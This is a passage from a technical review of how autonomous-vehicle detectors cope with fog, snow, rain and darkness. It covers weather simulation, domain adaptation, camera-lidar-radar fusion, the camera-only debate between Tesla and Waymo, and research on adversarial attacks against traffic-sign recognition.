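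| Detector | Cars, clear weather | Cars, dense fog | Cars, dense fog, after fog training | Pedestrians, dense fog | Pedestrians, dense fog, after fog training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PV-RCNN | 77.05 | 46.00 | 47.38 | 41.92 | 40.65 |
| PointRCNN | 76.52 | 45.03 | 47.99 | 38.38 | 43.47 |
| SECOND | 75.20 | 42.99 | 44.01 | 35.37 | 37.06 |
| Part-A² | 73.79 | 38.15 | 42.75 | 39.29 | 38.29 |
| PointPillars | 74.64 | 35.23 | 39.14 | 25.35 | 29.51 |

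All five detectors improved on cars, and their scores for cars in clear weather changed by less than one point. But the training closed only 3 to 13 per cent of the gap between clear weather and dense fog. Training probably cannot close the whole gap, because the fog has removed the points. Two detectors became worse at finding pedestrians.

The simulator assumes that fog is uniform and that every surface has the same reflectivity. It also calculates how much light the fog scatters back from visibility alone, although this depends on droplet size. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) replaced this method with a calculation based on droplet sizes. In dense advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface, accuracy for cars fell by about 10 per cent. In moderate fog, the two methods gave comparable results.

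Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022), in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection*, simulate individual snowflakes because flakes are too large and too far apart to treat as a uniform medium. Their program places flakes at random around the sensor, with realistic sizes and a density that depends on the snowfall rate. It calculates what share of each beam every flake blocks, adds up the echoes from the flakes and the object, and records the strongest echo as the point. A second program removes points from the road surface, because a wet road reflects much of the beam away from the car.

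Applying both programs to one training frame in ten improved all seven tested detectors on cars in real heavy snow, by 0.5 to 2.1 points. The best, PV-RCNN, rose from 39.69 to 41.79. Trained without the simulation, it scored 45.36 in clear weather. Its gain in heavy snow was smallest between 50 and 80 m, the distances that matter most for stopping from high speed, where its score rose only from 8.03 to 8.85.

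### Simulated rain can make a detector worse

In *WILD SAM*, Khatounabadi, Lu and Radha (2026) tested LISA, a rain and snow simulator. They trained lidar detectors on summer recordings from the MSU-4S dataset, plus a copy of each frame with simulated rain or snow, and tested them on real rain and snow from the same dataset. Training with simulated snow raised one detector's mean AP in real snow from 24.33 to 31.97, but training with simulated rain lowered another detector's mean AP in real rain from 21.40 to 20.19.

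A network trained on simulated rain may learn to cope with a quirk of the original recordings instead of with rain. In *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors*, Li, Wang and colleagues used LISA to add rain to the KITTI dataset. Detectors lost about 26 points of AP for cars at both the lightest and the heaviest rain settings, which is not how real rain behaves. Li and colleagues suspect that the loss comes from points that KITTI records with an echo strength of zero, since any simulated drop can block them. About 59 per cent of the points on cars have this value but only 10 per cent of those on pedestrians, for whom the loss was 2.4 points of AP.

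### Half clean, half corrupted

*Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* describes a simple recipe for improving robustness: make one corrupted copy of every training frame and train on both. The copies contain one of six corruptions, all at severity 4 of 5: missing points, extra points, random errors in position, scattered background points, rain or snow. The study also trains the network in a particular order and makes it smaller to save computing time. A comparison with full-size detectors shows what the equal mixture does without these other changes. The scores are for cars; the KITTI figures are for moderate difficulty, and the ONCE figures are averages over three distance ranges:

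| Detector and dataset | Clean data, original | Clean data, mixed training | Corrupted data, original | Corrupted data, mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN, KITTI | 80.65 | 80.01 | 61.03 | 64.73 |
| SECOND, KITTI | 81.61 | 78.02 | 62.17 | 67.84 |
| PointRCNN, ONCE | 43.78 | 43.48 | 25.02 | 32.20 |
| SECOND, ONCE | 68.74 | 69.74 | 35.92 | 46.32 |

Scores on corrupted data rose by 4 to 10 points, but scores on clean data fell in three of the four cases, by up to 3.6 points. Training on an equal mixture of clean and corrupted frames treats both as equally important. For SECOND on KITTI, the gain would outweigh the loss only if at least about 39 per cent of driving took place in corrupted conditions, assuming that a point of AP matters equally in both conditions. A developer might accept the loss even below that share, because a wet road leaves less room to correct a late detection.

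The full method with the smaller network had a much worse trade-off for pedestrians in one case, lowering SECOND's score on KITTI from 51.15 to 45.01 on clean data while raising it from 36.89 to only 37.70 on corrupted data. Distance also matters. Beyond 50 m on ONCE, mixed training raised PointRCNN's score for cars on corrupted data by about a tenth of a point.

Training a network first on the frames that corruption affects least may improve its accuracy. To find these frames, seven existing detectors process each clean frame and its corrupted copy, and a program measures how much their detections change. The network then trains on the pairs in order, starting with those that changed least. A full-size PointRCNN trained this way scored 82.12 for cars on clean KITTI data and 67.12 on corrupted data, compared with 79.59 and 64.86 when trained in random order.

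As with RoboDistill, the training and test corruptions match. Here one toolkit produced both at the same severity, and the study didn't test real weather, so the gains don't show how the network would handle it. The toolkit appears to be Li and colleagues', whose rain has the zero-strength problem on KITTI, so some of the improvement on that dataset may come from learning to handle an artefact. Khatounabadi and colleagues found that using the same rain simulator reduced accuracy in actual rain, which shows that the risk is real.

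### Weather from image generators

Developers can also add bad weather to camera images using a network that has learned its appearance from examples. CycleGAN, one of the older methods, needs both clear and rainy images, but they don't have to show the same streets. One network turns clear images into rainy ones and a second turns them back. Training penalises differences between the original image and the version converted back, while further networks try to distinguish generated images from real ones. World models, which predict how a whole scene develops over time, can extend this approach to video.

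Generated weather, like the severity levels in KITTI-C, has no physical units. Its labels are also less reliable than those of a physical simulation, because the generator may paint over a distant pedestrian or add a shape that resembles one, so that the old labels no longer describe the image. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, argue that synthetic images cannot fully reproduce the noise and artefacts of real sensors, though they didn't test this by training on such images. The test that exposed the problem with simulated lidar rain would also work here, with detectors trained with and without the generated images and then compared on real rain.

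### Learning from real weather without labels

Recording a drive through rain takes much less work than labelling the recording. Gohari and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million camera frames on four kinds of route in fog, rain, snow, low sun, dim light and darkness. After removing unsuitable and nearly identical frames, they had 156,345 left and labelled 750 of them by hand.

Domain adaptation uses the remaining, unlabelled recordings. In its simplest form, a detector trained in good weather generates labels for the bad-weather recordings, called pseudo-labels, and is then trained on them as if they were correct. This can reinforce the detector's own mistakes. If it misses a pedestrian in the snow, for example, the pseudo-labels mark that pedestrian as background.

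Khatounabadi and colleagues address false pseudo-labels in lidar data by changing the data to fit the labels. If a box contains fewer than 50 points for a car or 20 for a pedestrian, their program moves those points onto the surface of a well-scanned object of the same class from the summer recordings. A bush that the detector mistook for a car then has the shape of a car, which makes the label correct. The method does not help with objects that the detector missed.

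In real rain, adding the repaired frames raised mean AP from 21.40 to 25.42. Adding simulated rain as well made almost no difference (25.55). In snow, the repaired frames alone gave 30.33 and the combination 31.32, slightly less than the 31.97 from simulated snow alone. These gains are useful, but the detector tested in rain averaged about 56 in summer, so adaptation recovered only an eighth of the loss. Traffic and scenery may also differ between the seasons, so rain itself may account for only part of this gap.

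### Conditions absent from the training data

No developer can record or simulate every condition, so it matters whether training on one kind of corruption helps with another. Hahner and colleagues trained their seven detectors with simulated fog and tested them in real heavy snow. Two improved slightly, one stayed the same and four became worse. Training with snow simulated by LISA instead of their own simulator helped only one of the seven.

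Khatounabadi and colleagues found better transfer between rain and snow, using both simulated frames and real frames with pseudo-labels. Their results give these average gains over cars, pedestrians and bicycles:

| Detector | Adapted to | Gain in real rain | Gain in real snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel R-CNN | Rain | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Voxel R-CNN | Snow | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| PV-RCNN++ | Rain | 4.2 | 4.9 |
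| PV-RCNN++ | Snow | 4.9 | 7.0 |

One study of lidar detectors adapted to rain and snow concludes that the two have similar effects on lidar data. But the detectors adapted to snow did better in rain than those adapted to rain, which similarity alone doesn't explain. The rain-adapted detectors may have done worse because they trained on simulated rain. Some of the improvement from adaptation may also come from training on many more frames from the same dataset, whatever the weather in them. A control adapted with unlabelled summer frames would have separated the effect of weather from that of extra data.

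### Removing the snow first

Developers can try to clean the data before it reaches the network, instead of changing the network itself. Snowflakes tend to produce isolated lidar points, while solid objects produce clusters, so the usual filters delete points with too few close neighbours.

A distant pedestrian also produces few points, and they lie far apart. With beams 0.2° apart, neighbouring points on a surface are about 3.5 cm apart at 10 m and 28 cm at 80 m. A filter that requires several neighbours within 20 cm would keep a pedestrian at 10 m but delete the same person at 80 m. The DROR filter reduces this problem by searching a wider area at greater distances, but it still removes valid points. In the tests by Hahner and colleagues, it lowered the scores of all seven detectors in heavy snow, light snow and clear weather. PV-RCNN's score fell by 1.1 points in heavy snow and 3.9 in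 clear weather.

Li and colleagues tested a filter that compares each point with a cluster of 50 neighbours. It increased the average loss for cars under corruption from 11.0 to 13.6 points of AP, but it helped against randomly scattered background points and slightly improved the average for pedestrians. However, a pedestrian at 80 m has only a dozen or so points, so the filter would have to fill the rest of each cluster with points on the road or a wall.

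Some lidars record both the strongest and the last echo of each pulse. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* keeps only points that appear in both sets, assuming that a solid object stops the beam and that any other point is noise. This filtering mostly raised scores in dense fog, though usually by about a point or less. But a beam can clip a pedestrian's shoulder and continue to a wall behind, and if the shoulder returns the stronger echo, the filter discards a real point on the pedestrian. The snow simulation assumes a beam that spreads by 0.003 radians, which makes it 24 cm wide at 80 m, about half the width of a person, so partial hits are likely to be common at that distance.

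### Larger pretrained models

Large vision models learn from far more varied images than a driving dataset contains, so they might already cope with bad weather. Gohari and colleagues compared three camera models on their 750 hand-labelled images without training any of them on the new data. YOLOv8 is fast enough to run in a car. Co-DETR is a large transformer, and SAM3 is a still more general model that finds whatever objects a text prompt names. The table averages their mAP over the four routes:

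| Condition | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | SAM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 35.1 | 60.5 | 59.1 |
| Rain | 36.9 | 59.5 | 58.4 |
| Snow | 34.8 | 55.8 | 53.8 |
| Fog | 33.2 | 58.0 | 60.8 |
| Low light | 39.6 | 54.6 | 59.7 |
| No light | 25.5 | 30.9 | 45.0 |

Both large models are much better than YOLOv8 overall, but they aren't necessarily more robust. On the one route that the team also recorded in good light, Co-DETR led YOLOv8 by 19 points, the same as its average lead in bad conditions, so it may simply be a better detector in all conditions. SAM3's clearest advantage is in darkness. But each combination of route and condition has only 30 images, so the individual results are uncertain. The comparison also ignored detections with a confidence below 0.5, which penalises a model that gives correct detections low scores.

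The large models are too slow to run in a car, so Gohari and colleagues used SAM3 to label the remaining images and trained YOLOv8 on those labels. Its average rose from 34.19 to 50.23 with no loss of speed, a far larger gain than any of the lidar methods achieved. Part of that gain probably came from adapting to these cameras and roads rather than to weather, since the original YOLOv8 had been trained on everyday photographs and scored only 41.72 on the campus route even in good light. The test images were not in the training set, but they came from the same drives, and some training images may have been recorded half a second before or after a test image. A test on new roads would show how much of the improvement carries over.

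All three original models scored lowest on the unlit highway: 12.88 for YOLOv8, 25.62 for Co-DETR and 26.82 for SAM3. Gohari and colleagues attribute this to motion blur combined with a lack of contrast. SAM3's labels are least reliable in these images, and when YOLOv8 trains on them, any pedestrian SAM3 missed is treated as background. More unlabelled night recordings would not correct that error, but lidar or radar recordings of the same road could reveal the pedestrian.

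## Combining cameras, lidar and radar

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings, so that one sensor can make up for what another misses. For example, a pedestrian hidden by noise in a night-time camera image may still return a clear lidar echo. How well this works depends on the processing stage at which the software combines the data and how often the sensors fail at the same time.

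### Raw data, features or finished detections

*Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2023) groups camera-lidar detectors by whether they use early, deep or late fusion.

Early fusion combines the data at the input. The software projects each lidar point into the camera image and attaches the colour or image features it finds there. The detector then processes these points. If a pedestrian's dark coat returns no lidar points, the software has nothing to attach the image data to, and the detector can miss the pedestrian even if they are clearly visible in the image. The sensors must also be accurately aligned, because an error of 1° shifts the match by 1.4 m at 80 m, almost three times the width of a pedestrian.

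Deep fusion combines features that one branch of the network learns to extract from images and another from the lidar point cloud. Both branches usually place their features on a shared bird's-eye-view grid, which represents the road from above, and further layers detect objects from the combined grid. Because training adjusts all the layers together, the detector can use evidence that would be too weak in either sensor alone. But the final layers also come to depend on both sets of features. If the lidar branch outputs zeros or nonsense, the combined features may resemble nothing in the training data, and the detector can fail even where the camera branch still works.

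Late fusion runs a complete detector for each sensor and then merges their boxes. If the lidar fails, its boxes are lost but the other sensor's boxes are unaffected. Yu and colleagues point out that such systems are hard to train as a whole and need three separate modules. Late fusion can also lose weak evidence. If both detectors give a pedestrian a confidence of 0.4 and discard everything below 0.5, the merging program never receives either box.

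The rule for merging the two detectors' obstacle lists also matters. If the car brakes for an obstacle in either list, it misses only what both detectors miss, but it also brakes for either detector's false positives. Braking only for obstacles in both lists reduces false alarms but misses more obstacles.

### The value of a second sensor

Suppose that a camera detector and a lidar detector each miss 1 per cent of obstacles, and the car brakes if either reports one. If the misses are independent, both detectors miss the same obstacle with a probability of 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01 per cent. If they are not, the probability is

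$$P(\text{both miss}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the miss rate of each detector and $\rho$ the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both detectors always miss the same obstacles. For a correlation of 0.1, the result is 0.0001 + 0.00099, or about 0.11 per cent, which is eleven times as many joint misses. When the camera misses an obstacle, the lidar now misses it too in 11 per cent of cases instead of 1 per cent.

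Rare bad weather alone can cause a correlation of this size. Suppose 1 per cent of encounters happen in heavy snow, and each detector misses 32 per cent of obstacles in heavy snow and 0.7 per cent otherwise. Each detector then misses about 1 per cent overall. Even if the misses are independent within each kind of weather, both detectors miss the same obstacle in about 0.11 per cent of encounters, and more than nine in ten of these joint misses happen in the snow.

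A third sensor helps most if its weaknesses differ from those of the first two. In this example, adding another lidar detector that is just as poor in snow would reduce the joint misses by a factor of about three. Adding a radar detector that missed one obstacle in five, whether or not it was snowing, would reduce them by a factor of five, even though its overall miss rate is 20 times that of the lidar detector.

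Developers need a lot of data to measure the correlation between the sensors' misses. A test with 10,000 obstacles would contain about 11 joint misses if the correlation were 0.1, and about one if the misses were independent. In a test without snow, the misses would probably appear independent.

### Weather that affects several sensors at once

Fog, falling snow and low sun can each degrade camera and lidar data at the same time. Fog barely affects radar, but wheel spray can coat the camera lens, lidar window and radar cover together. An attacker can also target several sensors at once.

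Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model against Weather Corruption*, measured the effect of corrupting one sensor's data or both. They trained fusion detectors on clean KITTI recordings and tested them in simulated weather. One of these detectors, VirConv, converts parts of the image into extra 3D points and adds them to the lidar's. Its AP for cars was 87.92 on clean data. These are its scores at the heavier of two severity levels:

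| Simulated weather | Only camera data corrupted | Only lidar data corrupted | Both corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 82.94 | 85.12 | 76.89 |
| Rain | 82.86 | 76.98 | 57.02 |
| Snow | 82.53 | 77.13 | 55.19 |
| Strong sunlight | 85.67 | 80.69 | 78.42 |

Snow in the camera data lowered performance by 5 points and snow in the lidar data by 11, but snow in both lowered it by 33, about twice the sum. When only one sensor was corrupted, the clean one compensated for it. A test that corrupts one sensor at a time would therefore greatly underestimate the effect of a snowstorm. In sunlight, the combined loss was just the sum of the two separate losses.

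Another detector, 3D-CVF, scored 78.92 on clean data. In heavy snow, it scored 48.48 when only the lidar data was corrupted and 47.43 when the camera images were corrupted too, so clean images helped it very little. A car using this detector would have little redundancy when snow affected the lidar, despite having both sensors.

### What happens when the lidar fails

Yu and colleagues wrote software that adds sensor faults to the nuScenes and Waymo datasets. On nuScenes, the fusion detectors PointAugmenting, MVX-Net and TransFusion had mAP scores of 46.9, 61.0 and 66.9 with all sensors working. All three depended on lidar and scored zero without any lidar points, even though the cameras still worked. DETR3D, which uses only cameras, scored 34.9.

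Losing cameras did much less harm to some detectors. With only the front camera left, TransFusion still scored 64.4, although MVX-Net fell to 17.5.

A lidar can also fail on a single object. In a recording from a commercial vehicle on a rainy day, a white car returned a normal number of points while a black car beside it returned almost none. Yu and colleagues simulated this by giving each object a 50% chance of losing its lidar points. TransFusion's score fell from 66.9 to 34.6, even though the missing objects were still in the camera images.

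The researchers applied each fault to every frame, so the results measure how much harm a fault does but not how often it occurs. By their standard, a good fusion detector that loses one sensor should never perform worse than a detector built for the remaining sensor alone.

### Adjusting the weight of each sensor

One way to approach that standard is to give a sensor less weight when its data carry less information. Bijelic and colleagues, in *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog* (2019), did this with entropy, a measure of how varied a set of values is. If a share $p_i$ of the pixels in an image patch has brightness $i$, the entropy of the patch in bits is

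$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

In the earlier fog example, a coat and a wall had brightness values of 20 and 100 in clear air but 183 and 190 in fog. A patch with pixels spread evenly from 20 to 100 would have an entropy of 6.3 bits, while one with pixels spread evenly from 183 to 190 would have only 3 bits. The fusion network uses these differences in entropy to adjust how much each sensor contributes.

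The accompanying dataset, also used in the fog-training experiments, includes data from cameras, lidar, radar, a far-infrared camera and a gated near-infrared camera, which records light only from a chosen range of distances. On hard cases, the method beat earlier fusion methods by more than 8 per cent AP in clear weather, fog and snow, and ran in real time. This is an important early result, but the method relies on entropy, which measures variety rather than usefulness. Grain in a night image also raises entropy, so the measure works better in fog than in darkness.

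Training can also prepare a network for a missing sensor. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?*, randomly removed the lidar data from a quarter of the training examples and the camera data from another quarter, a method known as sensor or modality dropout. They also gave the detector two ways of placing image features on the bird's-eye-view grid. One branch uses lidar to estimate distances, and the other works from images alone. A small network called a router mixes their features:

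$$F = \alpha F_{\text{lidar-guided}} + (1-\alpha) F_{\text{camera-only}}$$

The router calculates $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, from the lidar features. A later gate adjusts the weights of the mixed image features and the lidar features at each grid position.

Zhang and colleagues added this system, Grace-BEV, to three existing detectors. These are the mAP scores on nuScenes for one of them, the version of BEVFusion developed at MIT:

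| Sensor data | Original detector | With sensor dropout only | With Grace-BEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66.9 | 56.1 | 68.3 |
| No lidar | 0.0 | 12.1 | 32.8 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 44.1 | 63.6 |
| Lidar covers only 120° ahead | 20.2 | 11.8 | 41.1 |
| Lidar reduced to 4 beams | 41.2 | 18.1 | 46.9 |
| Lidar points missing from objects at a rate of 0.5 | 34.3 | 22.5 | 59.9 |

Grace-BEV raised the scores of all three detectors without lidar from zero to between 32.8 and 34.7. The camera-only detector from which the training started scored 32.6, so Grace-BEV meets the standard of Yu and colleagues when the lidar fails completely. It adds almost no computing time. But the score is still only half of what it is with lidar, so the car would need to drive much more cautiously.

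Sensor dropout alone made this detector worse in every test except the one without lidar. The order of training also mattered. Zhang and colleagues first trained the camera branch by itself, then the router and the gate, and finally the whole network. Training everything together from the start gave scores of 41.6 on complete data and 4.8 without lidar.

The router contributed less to the recovery than the camera branch did. Its average $\alpha$, the weight given to the lidar-guided branch, fell from 0.81 with complete data to only 0.49 without lidar. Setting $\alpha$ to zero by hand gave a score of 31.6, only 1.2 points lower than with the router. Zhang and colleagues caution that $\alpha$ does not measure how reliable the lidar is, so a car could not use it as a warning signal. Larger networks did better without lidar; MEFormer, which has about twice as many parameters, scored 41.0.

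Grace-BEV helped much less when simulated weather corrupted both sensors. It raised BEVFusion's score from 50.0 to 55.4 in the heaviest fog, but only from 0.5 to 2.5 in the heaviest snow. At the next lower snow level, BEVFusion scored 7.0 and the lidar-only detector CenterPoint scored 11.9, which suggests that adding the corrupted images made detection worse. Grace-BEV raised BEVFusion's score there to 12.1, about the same as lidar alone.

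### Uneven progress against noise, fog and snow

*MambaFusion*, one of the two detectors with small average losses on nuScenes-C, adjusts the weights separately for each cell of the grid. It takes into account how many lidar points the cell contains, how far away it is and how well the camera views agree. Its average hides large differences between corruptions. The table compares it with the original BEVFusion and with RoboFusion, a 2024 detector that uses features from a large pretrained image model:

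| Corruption | BEVFusion | RoboFusion | MambaFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.45 | 69.91 | 74.9 |
| Random pixel noise in the camera | 64.44 | 66.73 | 74.6 |
| Interference between lidars | 67.32 | 68.68 | 74.9 |
| Rain | 66.13 | 67.58 | 69.3 |
| Strong sunlight | 64.42 | 67.24 | 68.0 |
| Fog | 54.10 | 67.01 | 66.5 |
| Snow | 62.84 | 67.12 | 65.2 |
| Part of the lidar's field of view lost | 27.17 | 39.48 | 46.0 |

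MambaFusion's score drops very little under pixel noise or lidar interference, each of which affects only one sensor. In snow, it loses 13 per cent of its clean score, compared with 4 per cent for RoboFusion. MambaFusion's developers explain that fusion helps less when the weather degrades both sensors, as the redundancy calculation would suggest.

Another detector, SeBFusion, scores 66.2 in fog and 66.6 in snow, according to *Semantic-Enhanced Bidirectional Multimodal Fusion for 3D Object Detection Under Adverse Weather* (2026). SeBFusion and MambaFusion both score lower in fog and snow than RoboFusion did two years earlier, so higher scores on clean data have not brought comparable progress in bad weather.

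Results reported under the name nuScenes-C are not always comparable. BEVFusion scores 62.84 in snow in the table above, but its five snow scores in the study by Zhang and colleagues average about 29. That study simulated the weather with its own procedure, which adds false lidar points, removes real ones and alters the image. The difference between the two versions of "snow" matters more than the few score points that separate the detectors.

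In *RobusTor3D* (2026), Yang, Yin and colleagues try to make fusion more robust by using general knowledge from a model trained on images and text. An image-to-text program describes each scene in a sentence, and the detector adds features from this sentence and the image to the lidar features. Training also makes features from different sources more similar when they come from the same scene.

After training on clean KITTI data, RobusTor3D had the highest mAP of the four detectors compared in every kind of simulated weather, but only at the lightest severity level. Its lead over SSLFusion, a 2025 detector, shrank from 2.3 points on clean data to about 0.4 in fog and 0.5 in snow. In fog it lost 5.7 points, while SSLFusion lost 3.8. Better detection in general therefore explains its lead in fog and snow at least as well as greater robustness does. In strong sunlight RobusTor3D was more robust,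 losing 1.2 points compared with SSLFusion's 4.0.

The tests in real snow are more informative. Yang and colleagues trained and tested several detectors on the Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions dataset. For cars, the fusion detector RobusTor3D scored 60.74, the next-best fusion detector 59.03 and the best lidar-only detector 52.58. Camera images can evidently help in snow if the network has been trained on snowy scenes. But another fusion detector, Graph-VoI, scored only 36.52, so adding a camera does not guarantee an improvement.

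A separate test used detectors trained on KITTI, which had seen none of the Canadian snow data in training. RobusTor3D scored 56.26, but a variant trained without fusing the image and text features scored 64.79, so fusion made the detector worse in unfamiliar conditions. The variant also scored higher than the full detector trained on the Canadian data, so the two tests may not have used the same frames.

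### Imaging radar

Radar is the sensor most likely to keep working when fog affects both the camera and the lidar. Older automotive radars measure an object's height poorly or not at all. Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, measures height as well as distance, direction and closing speed, and usually returns more points. This makes it easier to tell a stopped car from a bridge above the road.

Most current work combines imaging radar with lidar. *Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) describes two such detectors. 3D-LRF adjusts the radar's influence to the weather, while L4DR removes noise from the data and adjusts the weights of both sensors. The main test is K-Radar, a large dataset with lidar and imaging radar recordings from real bad weather. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) concludes from research on single vehicles that imaging radar is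 weather-resistant and affordable.

The evidence that fusion works in unfamiliar weather is weaker. The usual split of K-Radar puts the same kinds of weather in the training and test data, so a network that scores well in sleet may have trained on sleet. *RAF* (2026) notes that no earlier fusion method, including those with radar, handles weather that blocks only parts of the camera image, as drops on a lens do. A single weight for the whole camera would then be too high for the blocked parts and too low for the rest.

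### The dispute over camera-only driving

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021, and its production cars have no lidar. DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* describes how Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has defended this choice. In 2019 he predicted that systems using lidar would fail, and in 2022 he said that general-purpose automated driving had to rely on cameras and neural networks. In 2025 he said that lidar and radar could reduce safety because their data may conflict with data from the cameras.

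Waymo's sixth-generation vehicle has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars. The company's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, accepts part of Tesla's case for using only cameras. TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* quotes him as saying that people drive with just their eyes, so cameras are reasonable for a driver-assistance product or a system meant to "approximately match human performance". He argued that safety with "weak sensing" stops improving before it is good enough for a car with no driver. Laura Major, who heads the robotaxi company Motional, said that rivals often reach "90% performance" quickly with cameras alone, but that this is not enough without a driver.

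Experiments give some support to Musk's point about conflicting data. The fusion detectors that scored zero without lidar did worse than a detector using only a camera, and in unfamiliar snow RobusTor3D did better without fusing its images. But these are failures of particular networks, and Grace-BEV shows that training can prevent the worst of them.

Conflicting data are also not necessarily ambiguous. Suppose that a radar detects 80 per cent of pedestrians and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of the cases where nobody is there. The camera misses 1 per cent of pedestrians by day and 60 per cent on an unlit road, and rarely gives false alarms. Before either sensor reports, the odds that a pedestrian is present are 1 to 100. If the radar reports one and the camera does not, the odds become

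$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{0.8}{0.01}\times\frac{0.01}{1} = 0.008 \quad\text{by day}$$

$$\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{0.8}{0.01}\times\frac{0.6}{1} = 0.48 \quad\text{at night}$$

or probabilities of about 0.8 and 32 per cent. The same disagreement is probably a radar error by day and a good reason to slow down at night. The calculation assumes that the sensors' errors are independent and that the car knows how often its camera misses pedestrians in the current light. If it assumed the daytime figure at night, it would dismiss a real warning.

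The claim that cameras are sufficient is hard to test with public data. On nuScenes, the camera-only detectors above score between 33 and 35, about half the fusion detectors' scores. But nuScenes has only 700 training scenes, far fewer than a carmaker can collect, and its score penalises cameras for errors in distance. More data could narrow the gap considerably, except where the camera has recorded too little light to distinguish a pedestrian from the background.

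Darkness still seems to be a problem for Tesla. Musk recently named object detection in low light as one of the main obstacles to longer night hours for the company's robotaxis, according to DonanımHaber. The service ran until midnight when it began in Austin in June 2025, but Tesla later moved closing time to 22:00 and has since extended it to 23:00. In 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility.

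Dolgov's best example in favor of redundant sensors is a Waymo car whose wipers caught a tree branch, which blocked a camera. The car used its remaining sensors to drive itself back to the depot. This shows that redundancy helps when one sensor fails independently of the others, but it is weak evidence that redundancy helps in snow, which can affect cameras and lidar together.

Crash rates do not settle the dispute either. TechRadar repeats figures from the news site Electrek that strongly favour Waymo, but they are based on about 220 million driverless miles for Waymo and only 380,000 for Tesla. The services also differ in software, routes and operating hours. A fairer test would run both sensor sets on the same cars and roads, with a separate network trained for each set on the same amount of data.

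## Deliberate interference with perception

An attacker can study the network a car uses, or a similar one, and search for the change to its input that causes the worst error. Fog and random corruption are not tailored to the network in this way, so tests with random corruption are a poor guide to how a detector will cope with an attack.

Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. In the notation of the training formula, the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ to the sensor data $x$ that raises the loss $L$ the most:

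$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $\|\delta\|$ is the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ the largest size allowed. Size often means the largest change to any single pixel value. With $\varepsilon = 2$ on a scale from 0 to 255, for example, no pixel may change by more than two levels, which a person would hardly notice. Unlike training, this search leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image.

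Tiny changes can have a large effect because they add up. Suppose a network's score for "pedestrian" is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of equal magnitude $w$ but different signs. If random noise moves each value up or down by $\varepsilon$, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically changes by $\varepsilon w\sqrt{n}$. If an attacker chooses each direction to match the sign of the weight, the score changes by $\varepsilon w n$, which is $\sqrt{n}$ times as much. The pedestrian 80 m away in the earlier example covers about 17 by 5 pixels, or 255 values with three colour values per pixel, so the attacker's change has 16 times the effect of noise. For a pedestrian ten times as tall and wide in the image, the factor is 160. Real networks behave like a weighted sum only over small changes, but the calculation shows why a detector can be robust to pixel noise and still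 be easy to attack.

Someone at the roadside cannot adjust every pixel by two levels. They can put a sticker on a sign, and within the sticker the colours can change as much as the printer allows. The limit is then the sticker's area. For a light source, it is how far the light reaches and from which directions. The change must also keep working as the car approaches, so the attacker maximises the average loss over many views:

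$$\max_{\delta\in S}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(t(x,\delta)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of physically possible changes, and $t$ produces the image for one combination of distance, angle and lighting.

*Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023) describes an attack on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The attack alters the camera data only when an error is most likely to cause a collision. It requires access to the data inside the car, which someone at the roadside doesn't have.

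### Altered signs and production cars

Much of the research on altered objects concerns traffic signs. In a hiding attack, the network fails to detect a real sign, and in an appearing attack it detects one that does not exist. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists attacks that use stickers, natural-looking patterns, projected light, lasers and shadows. Many of them are white-box attacks, which require knowing the network's weights. Carmakers don't publish their networks' weights, so an outsider has to use a transfer attack, which means designing the altered sign on a public network and hoping that it also works on the one in the car.

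Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested transfer attacks on four production cars from model years 2023 and 2024. They reproduced three published hiding attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, using two public detectors. They then drove each car at 5 mph (8 km/h) towards altered stop signs or 25 mph speed-limit signs on an empty rooftop car park in sunshine. Some cars recognised only one type of sign, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public detector. The team tested each one three times.

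| Attack | Transfer success in the original paper | Success on production cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.7% |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time and two worked every time. Both successful combinations hid stop signs from the same car, which still recognised all the altered speed-limit signs. FTE's original paper reported success against an unnamed production car, but the attack fooled none of these four cars.

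Laboratory success rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an attack will fool an unfamiliar car. But the 6.7 per cent success rate is only an average, and an attacker who knew which altered sign worked on which model could probably hide stop signs from that model repeatedly. The slow speed may also have made the attacks harder by giving the car far more chances to recognise the sign. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 m at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph.

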